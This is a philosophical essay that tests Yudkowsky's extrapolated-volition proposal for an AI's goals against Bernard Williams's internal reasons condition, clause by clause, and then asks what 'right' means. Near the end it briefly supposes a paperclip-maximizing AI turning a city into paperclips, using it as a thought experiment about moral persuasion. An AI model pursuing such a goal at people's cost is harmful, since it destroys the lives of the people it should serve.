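These objections make the argument look so weak that Finlay doubts whether Williams ever gave it. Finlay sorts the usual readings along two lines. The first is whether "A could be motivated" means that A would be motivated if ideally rational, or that A would be motivated after sound deliberation. The second is whether S includes bare dispositions. Critics have found a flaw in each of the four resulting readings.

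| | S contains only desire-like attitudes | S also contains bare dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| **A would be motivated if ideally rational** | Williams assumes that rationality can only develop the desires people already have. Korsgaard and others deny this. | Williams assumes that an ideally rational A could have only motives to which the actual A is disposed. Anyone unsure about external reasons should be unsure of this too. |
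| **A would be motivated after sound deliberation** | Williams assumes that a belief cannot motivate anyone without an earlier desire. That is an unproved theory of motivation. | An external reason is by definition one that A has no disposition to be moved by. Step 1 then simply denies that there are any. |

Finlay thinks it unlikely that Williams defended such a poor argument for over twenty years. On his alternative reading, the argument begins from what the word "reason" means. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action also causally explain it, in terms of what the agent believed and wanted. The petrol case is a problem for this view, because the man's belief and desire explain his drinking but give him no reason to drink. Finlay takes Williams to have repaired the view by holding that a reason for A to do X explains why A *would be motivated* to do X after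 deliberating soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for the man to drink from it because it explains why he would be motivated to drink if he had his facts right.

A reason must explain why sound deliberation would move the agent to act, and if it is a reason *for him*, he must also be able to discover this explanation by deliberating. For Owen to have an external reason to enlist, his family's honour would have to explain why sound deliberation would move him to do so, independently of anything in his S. But what would move Owen depends on what he is like, so without information about his own psychology, he has no evidence for such an explanation and could not be justified in accepting it. Finlay thinks Williams was arguing mainly against Thomas Nagel, who in 1970 had defended the view that people can recognize reasons without such information.

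This reading explains why Williams kept asking what a person believes when they come to believe an external reason statement. It also helps with a puzzle that Sobel raises. Williams allowed sound deliberation to correct people's factual errors but not to supply moral or prudential concern they lacked, because every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that what people want does not settle what counts as sound deliberation. Even if all rational deliberators wanted to look at great works of art, sound deliberation would not have to take place in front of one.

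On Finlay's reading, Williams was asking which conditions a statement must mention to influence anyone who hears it. Telling an amoral woman what she would do if she cared about morality does not influence her. But if she is deliberating at all, she presumably wants her facts right, so telling her what she would do if she had them right may well influence her. Sobel's art lovers want to see the works but not to make their decisions in front of them.

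Finlay's reading is hard to reconcile with some of Williams's later work, however. It treats deliberation as partly a search for evidence about what one would do, with one's motives as the evidence. Queloz quotes a late passage in which Williams says that, when people are deciding what to do, their motives are not mainly evidence for the conclusion but are expressed in it. Finlay does not claim that all deliberation is a search for evidence, and Williams may have changed his mind, but the passage fits badly with the kind of deliberation on which Finlay rests the argument.

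Finlay considers the opening claim about meaning the weakest point. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it may explain why acting would be good in some respect, as he believes, rather than why the agent would act. An externalist who thinks that honour makes enlisting good in some respect can accept that it cannot explain what Owen would do. The alternative argument is better constructed than the usual one, but it will mostly persuade people who already think about reasons as Davidson did.

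### Fragile reasons

Sobel also thinks that the conclusion is false, although he agrees with Williams that people's reasons depend on their motives, a view called subjectivism. Many subjectivists say that what is good for people, or what they have reason to do, depends on what they would want if fully informed. But full information can change a person a great deal. A woman who can't taste any difference between an expensive wine and a cheap one might, if fully informed, have a trained palate and love the expensive one. It is implausible that this makes the expensive wine much better for her as she is.

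Peter Railton and Michael Smith therefore treat the informed person as an adviser. They ask what the improved version of the woman would want the actual woman to want or do, rather than what she would want for herself. Sobel thinks this approach is clearly better, and argues that it is incompatible with Williams's condition. His example is a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but do not want to try again. A woman who knows the taste would advise her inexperienced self to try it, though it does not attract her. Sobel calls the inexperienced woman's reason "fragile", because gaining the knowledge needed to appreciate the reason destroys it. It is an external reason by Williams's definition, although it depends on her motives as much as any internal reason does.

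The example is less damaging than Sobel suggests. Williams required a sound deliberative route, which need not end in full information. A curious woman who hears that people are glad to have tried the taste can soundly conclude that she should try it too. Sobel would reply that the taste itself does not move her, but it is unclear whether her reason was ever the taste rather than the fact that she would be glad to have tried it. Sobel also takes Williams to rely on facts that nobody has yet discovered, but Williams's restriction to close and immediate facts would exclude them. The objection is stronger where any hint would spoil the experience, as with a surprise party. It would also be stronger against a theory that, unlike Williams's, asked what people would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant.

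### Internalism without the argument

On the usual readings, Williams's argument does not show that external reasons are impossible, and on Finlay's reading it depends on a disputed claim about meaning. Internalism may still be true. Cohon thinks externalists still have to find considerations that would move any well-informed and rational person, whatever that person's desires, and explain what mistake a person makes if they are not moved. To her knowledge, no externalist had done this when she wrote. An externalist who, like McDowell, does not call that person irrational avoids this form of the demand, but still has to explain what has gone wrong with a person who sees no reason to act.

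In his later writings, Williams suggests a different ground, that only internalism makes a statement about A's reasons distinctively about A. This explains why it seems wrong to tell Owen that he has a reason to be a soldier when all the facts cited in its favour are about his ancestors. But the doctor's statement is also about her patient in particular, since his body needs the medicine. A statement can be about someone without being about that person's motives, so an internalist would have to explain why the motives matter more than the needs.

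A defender of internalism also has to say how reasons and motives are linked. Sobel illustrates the choice with the American custom of Groundhog Day, on which a groundhog's retreat into its hole is supposed to predict six more weeks of winter, but not to cause them. Similarly, the motives that people would have after sound deliberation might reliably indicate their reasons without giving them those reasons. Williams's condition is compatible with this, though Sobel thinks that Williams leaned towards the view that motives do give people their reasons.

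Williams's argument alone therefore cannot show that an extrapolation limited to a person's own deliberation captures all of that person's reasons. To show that such an extrapolation does leave something out, a critic would need more than the argument's failure. They would have to produce a reason that the person has and that no such extrapolation would reach.

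## The steps of extrapolation compared with deliberation

An extrapolation stays within a person's own deliberation only if every change it makes to the person is a deliberative step. Yudkowsky summed up the changes in a formula he called poetic. The wish that matters is the one people would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The extrapolation should also proceed as they wish. These five clauses can apply to a single person, though others in the formula deal with agreement among many people.

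Yudkowsky called the procedure that works out the result a "dynamic", and warned that a procedure can have that name without showing what the person would want. Someone could use the name for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of the leaves. Nobody would accept the leaves as evidence of what Fred wants. Some changes therefore break the connection between the original person and the result, and the idea of a sound deliberative route offers one way to identify them.

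When a correspondent asked what "extrapolate" meant, Yudkowsky described reaching into a person's mind to insert new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, and seeing what they thought after growing up for fifty years. The AI would only estimate the result from a model of the person. Only the year of thinking is plainly something the person does. That alone does not put the other changes outside Williams's account, since he too corrected the false belief of the man with the petrol without waiting for him to discover his mistake.

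### Knew more

In the simplest case, extrapolation starts with Fred's mind as he asks for box A, when he wants the diamond but is wrong about where it is. It replaces his false belief with a true one, and the result is a choice of box B. Williams would agree that Fred has no reason to take box A. Fred also has a reason to take box B, though he doesn't know it, because the diamond's location is close enough to what he is doing.

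Yudkowsky gave four descriptions of what is wrong with handing Fred box A: Fred will be disappointed; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box; he wanted the box with the diamond, and chose A only because he guessed the diamond was there; and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. The third describes Fred as he is, and it fits Williams's account best. The others describe what he will feel or what he would choose under different conditions.

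All four favour box B here, but they need not always agree. Suppose that miners died digging out the diamond. If Fred knew this, he would not want the diamond and would choose neither box, but if he doesn't know, he will still be happy when he opens box B. Extrapolated volition is based on what he would choose if he knew. Williams could accept that choice too, provided that something already in Fred's S, such as sympathy for people who die at work, explains why the news would stop him wanting the diamond.

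Extrapolation and deliberation treat remote facts differently. In Yudkowsky's later statement, the extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows. Suppose that Fred the hunter-gatherer, after years of studying physics and computer science, would support one design of AI over another. Because Williams restricts the relevant facts to close and immediate ones, he would say only that Fred *would* have a reason to support that design if he knew more, not that he has one today.

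But this limit is about when a reason already belongs to Fred. It leaves open whether all his years of study count as deliberation. An extrapolated volition is by definition what Fred *would* want, so a reason that he would have may be all it needs. Yudkowsky also points out that some of Fred's present wishes apply to AI even without any schooling. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips. Learning the missing facts would only show him what such a machine would mean for things he already cares about.

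Knowledge can also change people without giving them anything to reason from. If Fred knew about every death in the world today in full detail, he might stop caring about any of them. His true beliefs would have made him indifferent through a kind of exhaustion, rather than by leading him to conclude that he had no reason to care.

### Thought faster

Someone wants a banana and plans to get it with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see a simple and elegant way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it. The extra thought would change the plan but not the desire for the banana. This is the same kind of practical reasoning as the traveller's choice of the night train, and Williams set no time limit on it.

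More thought can also change what a person wants. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations in the long run. If the talk changes this person's mind because they already care about living in peace, it is a deliberative route in Williams's sense.

In the 2004 essay, however, Yudkowsky stretched "think faster" to include thinking smarter, by transforming a person's existing mental processes in straightforward ways to use more computing power or more neurons. Speed alone only lets the person reach sooner what they would have concluded with enough time, but extra neurons might lead to conclusions they would never have reached, however long they lived.

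Williams's two wordings have different implications for a line of thought too complicated for Fred to follow. In the 1989 essay reprinted in *Making Sense of Humanity* (1995), Williams uses the phrase "could reach the conclusion". If that means reaching it with one's own mind, such a line of thought gives Fred no reason. The 2001 wording, which Queloz quotes, requires only that the route exist, and an argument of ten thousand steps may exist even if Fred would lose his place after fifty.

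The extrapolation would still have to follow a route from Fred's S. One test would be to show him the steps one at a time and see whether he accepts each. If he does, the new neurons have only helped him keep track of the argument, much as pencil and paper might. If they have also given him new emotions, he is no longer reasoning from the S he had. Yudkowsky refers to existing processes, which suggests that he meant only help with following the argument, but extra neurons might well do both.

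Lillehammer describes a bad deliberator who makes it hard to draw the line between deliberation and extrapolation. This man cannot imagine how his acts affect other people. He would want to act differently if he could, but only something like therapy would give him the ability. Lillehammer concludes that a wise internalist will not require people to be able to reach the new desire by deliberating as they are now. Such an internalist asks what people would want for their actual circumstances if they were able to deliberate soundly. This is very like accepting extrapolated volition. It is not clear that Williams would have gone that far. He let people use their imaginations to extend S, but this man would first have to be given the ability to imagine how his acts affect others.

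### Were more the people we wished we were

Yudkowsky explains this clause with two stories about Fred and a man called Steve. In one of them, Fred consciously believes that murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve. Yudkowsky says that murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would not be helping Fred. (He would refuse to do it anyway, but he wants to know whether it would count as help.)

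Williams would have to reach this result differently from Yudkowsky, who leaves the desire to kill Steve out of Fred's volition. Killing Steve would satisfy the desire directly, whereas the compulsive hand-washing was a symbolic response to guilt, and Williams did not exclude desires merely for being deviant. He would leave the desire in Fred's S and would probably have to say that it gives Fred some reason to kill Steve, but that Fred's convictions give him far more reason not to.

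In the other story, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but under extrapolation his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years even after he learned this. With less hatred, he would give up his plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

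The input is therefore Fred's hatred and a wish about himself. The change weakens the hatred, and the wish is supposed to justify the change.

Part of this is ordinary deliberation. If Fred learned that his concern for Steve's victims was a rationalization, he could use his own moral belief to conclude that he should not go through with the killing. Yudkowsky later gave a milder case, in which someone wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change their mind. They would have learned a fact about their own S and drawn a conclusion from it.

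Deliberation alone, however, is unlikely to weaken Fred's hatred. Williams counted patterns of emotional reaction as part of S, and people seldom stop hating someone just because they have concluded that they should. Fred's wish does give him an internal reason to *try* to hate less, perhaps by keeping away from Steve for a while, but it does not follow that he already has the reasons he would have if he succeeded. Similarly, a shy man who longs to be bold has a reason to practise speaking in front of people. If he were bold, he would also have a reason to volunteer a speech at his brother's wedding, but he may have no such reason now, because he would freeze in front of the guests.

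Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred as very similar to his regret after learning where the diamond was. Both regrets may be equally predictable, but only learning about the diamond corrects a mistake, since Fred can hate Steve without believing anything false. If self-modification were routine, Fred would at least have chosen the change, perhaps after sound deliberation. But what he wanted afterwards would still be an effect of the modification, not of his deliberation, just as a man who decides after deliberating to take a sleeping pill is put to sleep by the pill.

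The difference does not matter to Steve, because Fred's belief about hatred already leads to the same answer without any change in his emotions. It would matter if Fred had no such belief. It would also matter if he despised his own scruples as cowardice and wished he were ruthless, because the AI would then have to model him without them. Yudkowsky expects most people to wish they were kinder, but he admits that this is only an intuition. In his later statement, he concedes that better self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

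### Had grown up farther together

Yudkowsky includes social life in the extrapolation because people who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would turn out very differently from people who lived among others. The extrapolation starts with Fred's mind and the minds of the people around him, follows how they would change one another's opinions and characters over the years, and ends with Fred as he would be after growing up further in their company. This makes the extrapolation more realistic, and Yudkowsky also hopes that it will capture social forces that make people nicer.

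Williams allowed persuasion that helps people to imagine things properly, but not the Wingraves' rhetoric. He tried to say more about the difference in his later paper on persuasion. According to Bagley, he proposed that a conclusion may express a person's own reasons if a well-informed adviser could lead them to it openly and truthfully, working from the best understanding of what they want and what is in their interests. Bagley finds this inventive but perplexing, and notes that Williams did not work it out in detail.

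It still gives a usable test. A neighbour passes it if she truthfully tells Fred, who is fond of Steve's children, what Steve's death would do to them. But people who grow up together change mostly by copying each other, avoiding embarrassment and getting used to things, rather than through advice. A man who spends fifty years in another town may come home with a new accent and new views about punctuality without having reasoned his way to either.

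Williams had no objection to instilling motives in people. Near the end of *Internal and external reasons*, he asks whether it is rational for a society to bring people up with motives such as a sense of fairness. He answers that it is, insofar as the question is intelligible, and adds that we have reason to encourage such motives in others, for instance because we have them ourselves. But these are reasons for the people doing the encouraging. If a girl does not yet care about fairness, her parents' reason to teach it to her does not give her a reason to be fair, though her upbringing may give her the motive from which she will later deliberate.

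Fifty years among kind neighbours might teach Fred to care about strangers, just as the sister's anger might bring her brother to care about his aunt. That would show that Fred could change in this way, but not that he could do so by deliberating from his present motives.

Yudkowsky does not want to include every social influence either. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition might exclude some as not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But that exclusion would depend on what people want to be influenced by, whereas Williams excluded rhetoric because it bypasses deliberation. Someone who loves being swept along by patriotic songs might want the songs to count, but on Williams's view they still would not.

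### Extrapolated as we wish

According to Yudkowsky, a person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits that the person would want it to. The AI would therefore have to ask which of Fred's desires he wants included before working out his extrapolated volition. It would then remove the others and extrapolate from those that remain.

Williams does not filter out desires that a person wishes would not count. A man who likes sentimental pop songs has some reason to go to a concert of them, even if he is ashamed of liking them and wishes he didn't. Deliberation might lead him to stop liking them, or to decide that avoiding the shame matters more.

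It is also unclear which Fred decides what to include. If it is the wiser, extrapolated Fred, the AI needs his decision before it can begin, but cannot get it until it has finished. Yudkowsky discussed a similar circle in reply to Samantha Atkins, who had suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or group. He asked how the AI could know what was wiser except by looking at the judgment of the person using the word. He illustrated the problem with a made-up word, "flongy", which nobody can define by asking what definition they would choose if they were flongier. People can instead ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that wiser self would choose, while keeping track of how far they have gone. On his account, the extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self", because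 the volition it is meant to find is not yet available to guide it.

This passage is the closest the essay comes to Williams. He objected to external reasons because the agent would have no motivation to deliberate from, and a skyhook would likewise give people new wants without starting from anything in them. But Williams also required that the agent get there by deliberating. Reducing Fred's hatred needs no skyhook, since it starts from his own wish, though he might not be able to do it by deliberation.

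More knowledge and faster thought are a special case in this argument because Yudkowsky applies them before asking anyone what wisdom is. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes fixed minimum standards for AI, notes that extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence. It still describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want remains the test of a correct answer. Williams also corrected people's factual errors whether or not they asked for it. How Yudkowsky would treat a believer who wants his faith left uncorrected is less clear, since the believer may want his volition to take that faith into account.

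Letting people choose how their volition is extrapolated carries a further risk. Lillehammer points out that people can endorse principles of deliberation that nobody could follow. For example, someone who resolved to act only on false beliefs would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. Lillehammer also objects that it explains nothing to define sound deliberation by what people would want after deliberating soundly. Yudkowsky avoids this circularity by starting from people's present judgment and repeating the extrapolation until it settles. But it might settle on a bad method if each new version of a person approves of the faults inherited from the one before.

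### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expected extrapolations to be uncertain, and proposed three measures that he admitted were ad hoc.

*Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is. For example, someone may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person is muddled if they would complain indignantly about not getting the banana but would not want it after getting it. Fred is muddled about the boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty.

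*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of mind about Steve at this distance. At a long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible.

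Williams tolerated a different kind of vagueness, about which thoughts count as deliberation. Spread can be large even when it is clear what counts, as when a couple could soundly decide either to move to the country or to stay in town. A small spread also doesn't show that someone has deliberated, because a drug might change what people want in a perfectly predictable way.

Distance is closer to Williams's remark that one can conceive of deliberation more or less ambitiously. For Williams, more ambitious deliberation brings more reasons within a person's reach. Yudkowsky gives a volition less influence the more distant it is, especially if it favours doing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive can understand. He says this may not be a good reason to encourage people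 to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is one to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay, he comes to doubt whether such rules belong in the AI's initial procedure.

Muddle would have troubled Williams less because, as Lillehammer notes, he did not require sound deliberation to make a person's attitudes coherent. Someone with conflicting motives can have reasons on both sides. Yudkowsky later considered a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could still help this person by letting them choose from all three at once, or by working out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular.

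Williams could leave the boundaries of deliberation vague because he was explaining what statements about reasons mean, but an AI has to act or refrain from acting. Yudkowsky says that when there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He is stricter with human helpers. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and his friends should not claim to be following his volition against his protests.

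### The two procedures in notation

Let S be A's motivational set, and let R(S) be the set of admissible routes, the courses of thought that start from S and in which every step is sound. For any such route r, let M(r) be the motives that A has at the end of it. Williams's condition is then:

A has a reason to do X only if, for **some** r in R(S), M(r) includes a motive to do X.

For extrapolated volition, let P be a person's whole mind, including beliefs and abilities as well as S, and let P₀ be the same mind without the desires that the person does not want counted. K adds knowledge, F makes thought faster, B makes the person more as they wish to be, and T adds the years of growing up with others. W gives what the resulting person wants:

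EV(P) = W(T(B(F(K(P₀)))))

The formula for EV describes a single series of changes and what the person wants at the end, so nothing in it corresponds to the word "some" in Williams's condition. R(S) also allows only sound steps, while K, F, B and T can change a person in other ways.

The order of the changes can affect the result. If B came before K, the AI would try to turn Fred into a celestial being of pure energy, because he would not yet have learned that no such beings exist. If K comes first, only his wish to be free of hatred remains. The essay does not specify the whole order, and Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try a second order if the first gave no coherent answer for humanity.

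W is also a simplification. In *Collective Volition*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2004) said the question was what extrapolated people would *decide*, and that what they would want is a special case of this. He thought people's decisions do not always fit a consistent set of preferences.

### Seven routes out of ten

An invented example shows how the verdicts differ. Clara has not spoken to her father for six years and feels no wish to write to him. Suppose, unrealistically, that there are exactly ten admissible routes from her S. On seven of them she pictures his old age, or remembers the summer when he taught her to sail, and comes to want to write. On the other three she remembers their quarrel just as accurately and wants only to leave him alone.

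Williams's condition requires at least one route that ends in the motive to write. Seven of Clara's ten routes do, so she may have a reason to write. If one such route is also sufficient, as Williams was inclined to think, she does have a reason. The same would be true if only one of the ten ended that way. Because the other three routes end differently, she may also have a reason to stay silent. On Bagley's account, the weight of her reason to write may be indeterminate, since a consideration has a determinate weight for someone only if all their sound routes lead them to give it that weight.

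To extrapolate Clara's volition, the AI has to predict what she would want at the end of her deliberation, which depends on the route she takes. If the routes are equally likely, there is a 70 per cent chance that she would want to write. That leaves a large spread, and a cautious AI would leave the decision to her. But if Clara tends to brood, the seven routes that lead to writing might have only a 2 per cent chance each, or 14 per cent altogether, and the three that end in silence would share the other 86 per cent. The AI could then predict with some confidence that she would not want to write, although by Williams's condition she may still have a reason to.

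The verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose that none of the ten routes ends in a wish to write, because Clara's resentment blocks each one, but that she wishes she were less resentful. (Suppose also that she doesn't think writing might soften her, since that thought would give her another route.) The AI models her with less resentment, and this Clara immediately wants to write. Her extrapolated volition then favours the letter, while Williams's condition implies that she has no reason to write it. An extrapolation can therefore start entirely from a person's own motives and still end in a want that no deliberation from them would produce.

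### A verdict on each clause

By Williams's standards, none of the five clauses fails completely, and none passes without a condition.

| Clause | Could Williams count the change as deliberation? |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Yes, if the facts move the person through something already in S. If they are remote, the person only *would* have the reason. |
| Thought faster | Yes for more time. For more neurons, only on his 2001 wording, and only if each step is one the person could accept from their own S. |
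| Were more the people we wished we were | Yes for self-knowledge. No for altering emotions to fit a wish, though the wish can be a reason to try to change. |
| Had grown up farther together | Only for truthful persuasion that appeals to the person's own concerns. No for imitation, habit and upbringing. |
| Extrapolated as we wish | No, if it removes desires just because the person disowns them. Starting from the person's present judgment does agree with Williams. |

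## Whether the result counts as a want, a reason or what is right

An extrapolation is a prediction of what someone would want. People have used such predictions to give an AI its goal, to say what a person should value, and to explain what the word "right" means. Williams's condition is about reasons, so whether extrapolated volition is internalist depends on how the prediction is used as well as on how the extrapolation works.

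### A goal for an AI

In a question at the end of the 2004 essay, Philip Sutton asks what happens if someone disagrees with the result of CEV. Yudkowsky replies that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to move his own opinions closer to it. He says he might have missed something the AI had noticed, but the extrapolation might also be wrong, or he and most other people might want different things. He would prefer the AI not to show people its reasoning, because he wants them to work out their own philosophies.

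Yudkowsky does not claim that the result of CEV settles what people have reason to do. If it did, anyone who rejected a correct result would be mistaken about their reasons. He has his own moral philosophy, and he would refuse to help people get some things even if their extrapolated volitions agreed on them. He describes implementing CEV as just his "attempt not to be a jerk".

As a goal for an AI, then, CEV is neutral between internalism and externalism. An externalist might support it as a fair compromise, much as someone with firm views on taxation can support letting the voters decide. An internalist might oppose it on the grounds that it gives a machine too much power.

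Yudkowsky offers CEV as a way of finding out what to aim for, not as an account of what value is. An account of what value is has to be correct in every case, whereas a way of finding out can sometimes go wrong and still be the best one available. This difference matters for one of Sobel's objections to ideal adviser theories. A fully informed version of a man, used to a far richer life, might judge that the actual man would be better off dead. If such judgments make things good or bad for the man, death would be good for him. If they are only evidence of what is good or bad for him, we can conclude that the extrapolation has gone wrong and look for a better one.

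The 2004 essay treats the result as evidence of what is right. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. The judge would have nothing to check if whatever CEV produced were good by definition. Yudkowsky also says that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, so he thinks a moral view could be correct regardless of what humanity's extrapolated volition favoured. Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper likewise presents CEV as an alternative to programming any normative theory into an AI.

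Although CEV is not a theory of reasons, Yudkowsky's argument for building it appeals to motives that its builders already have. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by some mistake they cannot see. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist in their position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice he could accept, such as not trusting his present self. They then see that the same advice applies to them. Williams could count this as a deliberative route from their S, since it starts from their own caution. It would not move Dennis, another of Yudkowsky's characters, who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else whether they would want an AI's programmers to listen to Dennis, and does not try to persuade Dennis.

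### What a person should value

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, the person would care about it in the right way after some idealization. "Valuable for a person" here means that it gives that person reasons, so this view, unlike CEV, is about reasons, as Williams's is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, says in *Subjectivism and moral authority* that many people he knows hold a view of this kind and that he finds several versions plausible.

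This claim is the closest of the three to Williams's view, because it also makes people's reasons depend on what they would arrive at by thinking correctly from the attitudes they have. But it goes further than he did in at least three ways.

"If and only if" makes the idealized attitude both necessary and sufficient, whereas Williams argued only that a sound deliberative route was necessary.

The word "because" adds a claim about explanation. Suppose kindness were good regardless of what anyone wanted, and everyone with full information saw this and came to care about kindness. Things would then be valuable exactly when idealized people cared about them, but idealizing subjectivism would still be false, because their caring would not make kindness valuable. Williams's condition could be true in such a world.

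Idealizing subjectivists also want an overall verdict. Williams could say that Clara has a reason to write to her father and a reason to stay silent, without weighing one against the other. A theory of what Clara should value has to determine how much being reconciled matters compared with being left in peace. It can do so only if her possible extrapolations agree much more closely than Williams required, and they may well not.

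A smaller difference concerns full information. A woman who wants to see a film tonight has a reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know, so she would not want to look it up. This is no problem for Williams, since looking it up is an obvious step from what the actual woman wants. An idealizing subjectivist has to ask instead what the informed woman would want the uninformed one to do, as Railton does.

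Idealizing subjectivism is internalist in Williams's sense as long as the idealization changes people only in ways that sound deliberation could. If the idealization also removes Clara's resentment because she wishes she were less resentful, it can give her a reason to write that is not an internal reason. The view would still be subjectivist, because that reason would depend on her motives, but it would no longer meet Williams's condition.

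### What "right" means

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". This seems to conflict with the remark about moral authority, but that remark concerned humanity's extrapolated volition, while this reply would come from his own. He could trust his own without being obliged to follow humanity's.

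The fullest statement of this idea is Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry from a former reference site on AI alignment, with much the same text as the LessWrong page. According to the theory, what is right, for a given person speaking at a given moment, is a "logical constant", namely the standard that an extrapolation of that person's mind would arrive at. Like the product of two very long numbers, this standard is fixed even if nobody has worked it out or people guess it wrongly.

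The aim is to keep some ordinary beliefs about morality, such as that an uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody at the table notices, and that people can discover they were wrong about what is right. Arbital rejects the explanation that right actions carry some extra, invisible property, like a label. Its reasons are that there are no such labels, that people could not perceive them if there were, and that it is unclear why anyone should care about them.

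The number of apples on a table has the features we want, even though six apples have no "6" attached to them. Someone might miscount them, or be convinced by a drug that there are seven, but there would still be six. Even someone deeply confused about the nature of numbers can be sure that the number of apples is not a paperclip. Similarly, people who are unsure what belongs on a list of good things can be sure that the whole list is not "as many paperclips as possible".

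The comparison also explains how someone can learn about right and wrong from an extrapolation. Suppose a superintelligence tells a woman how many grains of sand she would count on a beach if she counted quickly and without error. She learns how many grains there are, although her brain does not determine the number. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI tells her that after enough thought she would not want to eat cows, she learns something about whether it is right to eat them.

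The comparison is weaker when two people differ. If they count the same apples without error, they will get the same number, but if an AI extrapolates their minds without error, they may still end up with different standards. A defender can reply that someone who skipped every third apple would not be counting, and that someone with a different standard is likewise following something other than what we call right. But that person can say the same about us, and the theory has no neutral way to settle the disagreement.

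### The pill

If "right" means what a person would want after extrapolation, people might seem able to make murder right by changing what they want. Suppose someone offers Martin a pill that will make him want to kill people, so thoroughly that even an extrapolation of his mind would favour killing. He might reason that there is no harm in taking it, because although he will then kill people, it will be right to do so.

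This reasoning fails because the constant is fixed. When Martin says "right", the standard comes from the mind he has now, and he applies it to every situation he imagines, including those in which his mind is different. Similarly, a man who says "If I'd grown up on a farm, I'd be taller than I am" is comparing an imaginary height with his actual one.

On this account, if Martin says now that killing would be right once he had taken the pill, his statement is true only if the standard extrapolated from his present mind favours killing in that situation. It does not. His mistake was to use the standard extrapolated from the mind he would have after the pill. If he took the pill, he would want to do something other than what is right.

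But if Martin takes the pill and then says that killing is right, what he says may be true. The theory gives each person a constant at each moment, so his word "right" should now get its standard from m₁. The earlier and later Martin seem to disagree, but they do not contradict each other, because they use "right" for different standards. The theory blocks a bad argument for taking the pill, but it also implies that some apparent moral disagreements are cases of people talking about different things.

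### The speaker and the agent

The theory of "right" and Williams's condition look at different people's minds. Suppose a teacher, Ruth, is talking about the bank robber.

- If Ruth says "He has a reason to leave the bank alone", her statement is true only if a sound deliberative route leads there from *the robber's* S.
- If Ruth says "It would be wrong of him to rob the bank", her statement is true if and only if the standard that comes from extrapolating *Ruth's* mind condemns the robbery.

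The robber's motives do not affect the second statement, unless Ruth's standard takes them into account. He therefore cannot make the robbery permissible by not caring about other people, which preserves part of the traditional idea that nobody can escape a moral demand that way. But he may still have no reason to comply. In that case Ruth could truly say that the robbery was wrong and that he had no reason not to commit it, and Williams could agree.

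If the robber says that there is nothing wrong with robbing banks, the truth of his statement depends on his own extrapolated standard, so it may be true. Yudkowsky does not assume that everyone would end with the same standard, and in his later account of CEV he calls it unlikely that every human being has the same implicit moral questions.

Suppose the robber himself asks what it would be right for him to do. He is now both speaker and agent, so both accounts start from his mind. If the extrapolation uses only sound deliberation, and the standard it reaches would move him not to rob the bank, he meets Williams's condition for having a reason to do what he correctly calls right. The two accounts therefore agree most when people deliberate about their own actions and least when they judge people very unlike themselves.

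Arbital calls the theory "externalist", but only in the sense that a powerful agent would not necessarily act on moral truths. This leaves open whether anyone has external reasons.

### The paperclip maximizer

A paperclip maximizer about to turn a city into paperclips knows what that will do to the people in it. On the extrapolated volition theory, its action is wrong, but no moral argument would stop it. It is not trying to do what is right, so it has not made a mistake about what is right.

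This is why defenders of the theory reject universal persuasiveness. If it were true, this one machine would show that there are no valid moral arguments. The Arbital entry points out that accepting this conclusion would achieve nothing, since it would not persuade the machine to act differently either. The entry recommends giving up universal persuasiveness instead, and treats the machine's indifference as no evidence about what is right.

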